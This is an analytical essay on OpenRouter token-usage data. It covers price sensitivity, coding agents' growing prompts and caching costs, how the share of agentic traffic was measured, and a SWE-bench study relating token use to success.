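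Borri and colleagues have a stronger case about prices. The first paper found that the average price per token had stayed roughly constant, but the price customers actually paid fell by about 30% over the same period of 2025, which list prices don't show. Another of their objections is mistaken. They write that Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share at about 48% of tokens, but the 2025 paper has it consistently below 30%. The 48% is Borri and colleagues' own figure for April 2026.

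Estimates of how strongly customers respond to price also differ. Hosts of the same open-weight model often charge different prices, so researchers can check whether the cheaper host gets more traffic. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host gains about 1.1% more tokens when it cuts its price by 1%. Borri and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own data and found no significant effect. Their margin of error is wide, but it excludes the 1.1% estimate. A simpler method that follows each model over time gives similar results in the two papers, 1.08% and 1.17%.

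Neither result is much evidence about Claude, because Borri and colleagues compared only open-weight models. OpenRouter can also choose the host automatically by price, so some of the response may come from its software rather than from customers. Aubakirova and colleagues include Claude and estimate that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But they compare different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic cut Claude's price and changed nothing else.

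The end of a free period comes closer to that experiment, because the price changes while the model stays the same. MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost almost two thirds of its traffic when its free period ended, so many of its users cared a great deal about price. But they had chosen a free model, and people who pay for Claude may well be less sensitive to price.

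## What the traffic shows about agents at work

Because a coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, its token use grows much faster than the amount of work it does.

### Why a coding task uses so many tokens

Suppose the first request has s tokens, which cover the agent's standing instructions, the list of available actions and the user's task. Each step then adds d tokens, made up of the model's reply and whatever the tool returned. The second request has s + d tokens, the third s + 2d, and so on. Over n requests, the prompt tokens add up to:

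n·s + d·n(n−1)/2

An agent whose first request is 15,000 tokens, and whose requests grow by 2,000 tokens per step, sends 2.16 million tokens over 40 steps. The last request is only 93,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent most of its contents many times. Doubling the steps to 80 raises the total to 7.5 million, about three and a half times as much, because part of the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

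Prompt caching lowers the price of this repetition. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million prompt tokens, $0.125 per million for prompt tokens already in the cache, and $10 per million completion tokens. If each reply has 400 tokens, roughly the average on OpenRouter in late 2025, the 40-step task uses 2.18 million tokens with or without caching. It costs $2.86 without caching and about 53 cents if the cache holds everything the model has already received. Almost half of the 53 cents still pays for repeated text.

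Real savings are usually smaller. Caches expire, sometimes within minutes, so a user who stops to study a proposed edit may pay full price for the whole conversation at the next step. Some companies, including Anthropic, also charge separately for putting text into the cache. In their earlier paper on stock returns, Borri and colleagues found that cached text made up roughly 40% to 50% of all OpenRouter tokens by April 2026. The share in the worked example is 95%, but the OpenRouter figure also covers ordinary chat, where there is less to reuse.

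The formula also overstates very long tasks, because agents shorten their histories. Roo Code, for example, could summarize older messages or leave them out of later requests.

### How long the requests are

Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, while programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000. These averages are approximate. The same study gives an average of about 5,400 tokens for prompt and completion combined, which is less than its figure for the prompt alone.

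Requests have since become much longer. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from OpenRouter's newer classification system, which labeled about 0.1% of requests between June 14 and October 11, 2026.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10.8% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 61,007 |
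| Agent tasks | 13.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 48,282 |
| Data extraction and transformation | 18.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 6,783 |
| Other | 56.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 9,477 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19,838 |

"Agent tasks" here means work such as carrying out a workflow or planning several steps ahead. Coding and agent tasks together make up a quarter of requests but two thirds of tokens. The average coding request is close to the 54,000-token average in the worked example.

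The labels have changed since late 2025, when programming had 50% of tokens. The old labels had no category for agent tasks, and some of the requests now in that category would probably have counted as programming before. A lower share for programming under the new labels therefore doesn't show that programming has declined.

Each label describes one request, which is usually one step of a longer job. General implementation accounts for about a third of coding tokens and debugging for a fifth. Another quarter goes to steps in which the agent reads and writes files or runs commands. These are small actions, but the requests average 50,000 to 60,000 tokens because each one includes the job's history.

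Closed models, including Claude, processed 26.2% of coding tokens in the sample and received 70.9% of the money, so Claude's share of programming spending in this period was at most about 71%. How much went to OpenAI, Google and other closed-model companies is unknown.

Cline and Kilo Code average more tokens per request than any type of coding request in OpenRouter's sample, where front-end work has the highest average at 78,000. In the 30 days to August 24, 2026, Kilo Code used 8.08 trillion tokens in 98.5 million requests, according to Codesota, or about 82,000 per request. Cline used 5.30 trillion in 48.3 million requests, according to Codesota's *Cline* (2026), or about 110,000 per request.

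One explanation is that people use these tools for long sessions, while the coding category also includes short questions from chat programs. But the average alone doesn't determine session length. With the same 15,000-token start, Cline's average of 110,000 tokens could come from 96 steps that add 2,000 tokens each or 40 steps that add 4,900 each.

Kilo Code used about 50% more tokens than Cline that month but made twice as many requests, so it used fewer tokens per request. Its autocomplete feature may partly explain this, since finishing a line of code takes much less text than a step in an agent's task. Kilo had extended autocomplete to the JetBrains code editors in December 2025.

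### The rise in agentic tokens

Every reply from a model comes with a finish reason, a label for why the model stopped, such as completing its answer, reaching a length limit or calling a tool. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues count a request's tokens as agentic if the reply ended in a tool call. By this measure, the agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

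| Month | Agentic share | Agentic tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.3% | 0.01T | 2.23T |
| April 2025 | 7.2% | 0.60T | 8.29T |
| May 2025 | 15.4% | 1.51T | 9.86T |
| June 2025 | 8.5% | 0.82T | 9.68T |
| September 2025 | 8.5% | 1.82T | 21.42T |
| November 2025 | 11.8% | 3.15T | 26.56T |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 5.60T | 26.01T |
| February 2026 | 44.8% | 21.47T | 47.91T |
| April 2026 | 53.9% | 49.19T | 91.23T |
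| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 76.8% | 371.10T | 483.26T |

(T = trillion tokens.)

The measure can both undercount and overcount agents' work. It leaves out the last request of a task, in which the model writes its closing summary and calls no tool. That request has only about 4% of the tokens in the 40-step example, but it would have more than a third in a three-step task. The measure also counts tokens as agentic when a chatbot looks up the temperature in Rome, though few people would call that an agent at work.

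A much larger problem with the 2025 figures is that they evidently don't count most of the traffic from Cline and Roo Code, two of the best-known coding agents, as agentic. Fradkin counted 547 billion tokens for the two in one week of April 2025, a rate of about 2.3 trillion a month, but the agentic total for all of OpenRouter that April was 0.6 trillion. With their traffic included, the agentic share for April would have been close to 30%, about four times the published figure.

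The likely cause is the format of the tool calls. Early coding agents had the model write tool calls as ordinary text between XML tags, then searched the reply for those tags. OpenRouter would have seen these replies as normal text answers. With native tool calling, the model returns the call in a separate, structured form, and the finish reason records it.

The three coding agents changed formats late in 2025:

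- Cline moved from XML to native calls in version 3.35, according to Plushcap's *October 2025 Summaries* (2025), at least for newer models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5.
- Roo Code switched in December. On December 16, Roo Code (2025) noted that OpenRouter users already had native calls by default, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn the XML option for new tasks.
- Kilo Code at first offered native calls through OpenRouter as an experiment, which Kilo turned on by default only for Claude Haiku 4.5. In mid-December it took over Roo Code's broader support.

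December is also when the agentic share nearly doubled. Agentic tokens rose by 2.5 trillion and all other tokens fell by 3 trillion, so OpenRouter's total fell slightly. This pattern would be expected if existing agents had simply started to label their tool calls differently. Other things also changed that month, so the format probably explains only part of the jump.

It can't explain the later growth. In September 2026, OpenRouter processed 14 times as many agentic tokens as all the tokens it had processed in December. Agents did come to account for most of the traffic, but they started from a much higher share than 8.5%.

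The start of the series is unreliable for a similar reason. The first agentic tokens in the data date from January 18, 2025, and OpenRouter's *Standardized finish reasons* (2025) announced uniform labels across models five days later. The near-zero share in January may mostly reflect the start of record-keeping.

### One large account and one product launch

The agentic share doubled to 15.4% in May 2025 and fell back in June. OpenRouter's web version of *State of AI* attributes a spike in tool use in May to a single large account. If everyone else's agentic share was between the April and June levels, this account used around 0.8 trillion agentic tokens, about half of the May total. The same number of tokens would have changed the September 2026 share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

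Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues emphasize a different event, the release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025. The agentic share had been flat since June, and it rose every month after the release. But it rose by only about three points in the first two months. The big increases came in December and February, after the coding tools had begun to change formats and while other agents were spreading.

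Claude Code was also a small part of this traffic, with at most 6% of OpenRouter's agentic tokens in March 2026. OpenClaw used about eight times as many that month. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same day as Claude Code 2.0, and every agent on OpenRouter could use the new model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that it quickly gained share among requests that offered tools. The model may therefore have affected OpenRouter's traffic more than the new version of Claude Code did.

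These details matter because Borri and colleagues use the series to study hiring. They estimate how closely each company's share price followed weekly growth in agentic tokens, and treat companies with a stronger link as more exposed to AI agents. Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed before the Claude Code release had 4.73% lower growth in job postings over the following six months.

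That exposure estimate uses the 26 weeks up to late September 2025, which include the May spike. One customer's activity therefore helped determine which companies counted as exposed. A second estimate pools many months and depends less on that window. At 2.11%, it is smaller but still statistically significant. However, some of its windows include the December change of format, which creates a separate measurement problem.

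### Whether more tokens mean more success

OpenRouter records requests, so its data don't show how many tokens a whole task takes or whether the agent completed it. Bai, Huang and colleagues measured both by running OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from software projects with tests that check each solution. Each of eight models attempted every task four times without human help, for 16,000 runs. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, Kimi K2 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

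When the same model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

A high token count can therefore be a sign of trouble as easily as a sign of productive work. This doesn't mean that a spending limit would make agents more successful, because the researchers ranked finished runs by cost, and getting stuck makes an agent use more tokens.

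Models also differed consistently in token use. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used at least 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Task difficulty doesn't explain the differences, because the models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that none of them solved. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest success rate. It used about 2 million more tokens on the tasks that every model failed than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

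These differences in token use affect any ranking by tokens. A Cline user who switched from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would add about 1.5 million tokens per task to Cline's total without getting any more work done. Claude would also gain more tokens than GPT-5 lost. Later versions of Kimi may use fewer tokens than the one in the experiment, but some of a model's token share can come from inefficiency.

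Token counts are a poor guide to difficulty too. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer. Tasks with longer estimates tended to use more tokens, but the correlation was weak (0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

The models couldn't accurately predict their own token use either. Bai and colleagues asked them to inspect a task and estimate how many tokens they would use. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate.

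The experiment covered only one agent, OpenHands, and eight models that are now about a year old or older. A different agent might manage its history better. The dollar figures for GPT-5 are probably too high, because the cost formula uses a fifth of the normal price for cached text, while the list price is a tenth of the normal price. The token counts don't depend on that formula.

The move to native tool calls may have reduced token use while raising success rates. Plushcap's summary of Cline's announcement reports about 15% fewer tokens after the change. Roo Code's *28 Releases. 31 Days* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from about 27% to about 95% in an internal test. The second figure deserves little weight because the post doesn't describe the test and still contains an editor's reminder to add its definition and sample size. But if native calls made agents more reliable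 with fewer tokens, a tool's token total could have fallen because the tool had improved.

### What the logs leave out about supervision

The growth of agentic tokens shows that models increasingly work through long conversations and ask programs to act, but not how closely people supervise this work. Roo Code told its users in December 2025 that the agent would do nothing without their approval, but Kilo Code had a "YOLO" mode that, according to the release notes for *Kilo-Org/kilocode v4.118.0*, approved every request automatically.

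Counts of requests, tokens and tool calls don't show how closely a programmer supervises an agent. If one programmer reads each proposed edit before accepting it and another leaves the agent unattended in YOLO mode, OpenRouter records the same counts for both as long as the agents take the same steps. The time between requests might help distinguish them, but the published figures don't include it.

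Kilo Code can also run up to four agents at once on separate copies of a project. The four agents might each work on a different feature, or all try the same one so that the programmer can keep the best version. Both approaches would use about four times as many tokens as a single agent, even though the second produces only one feature.
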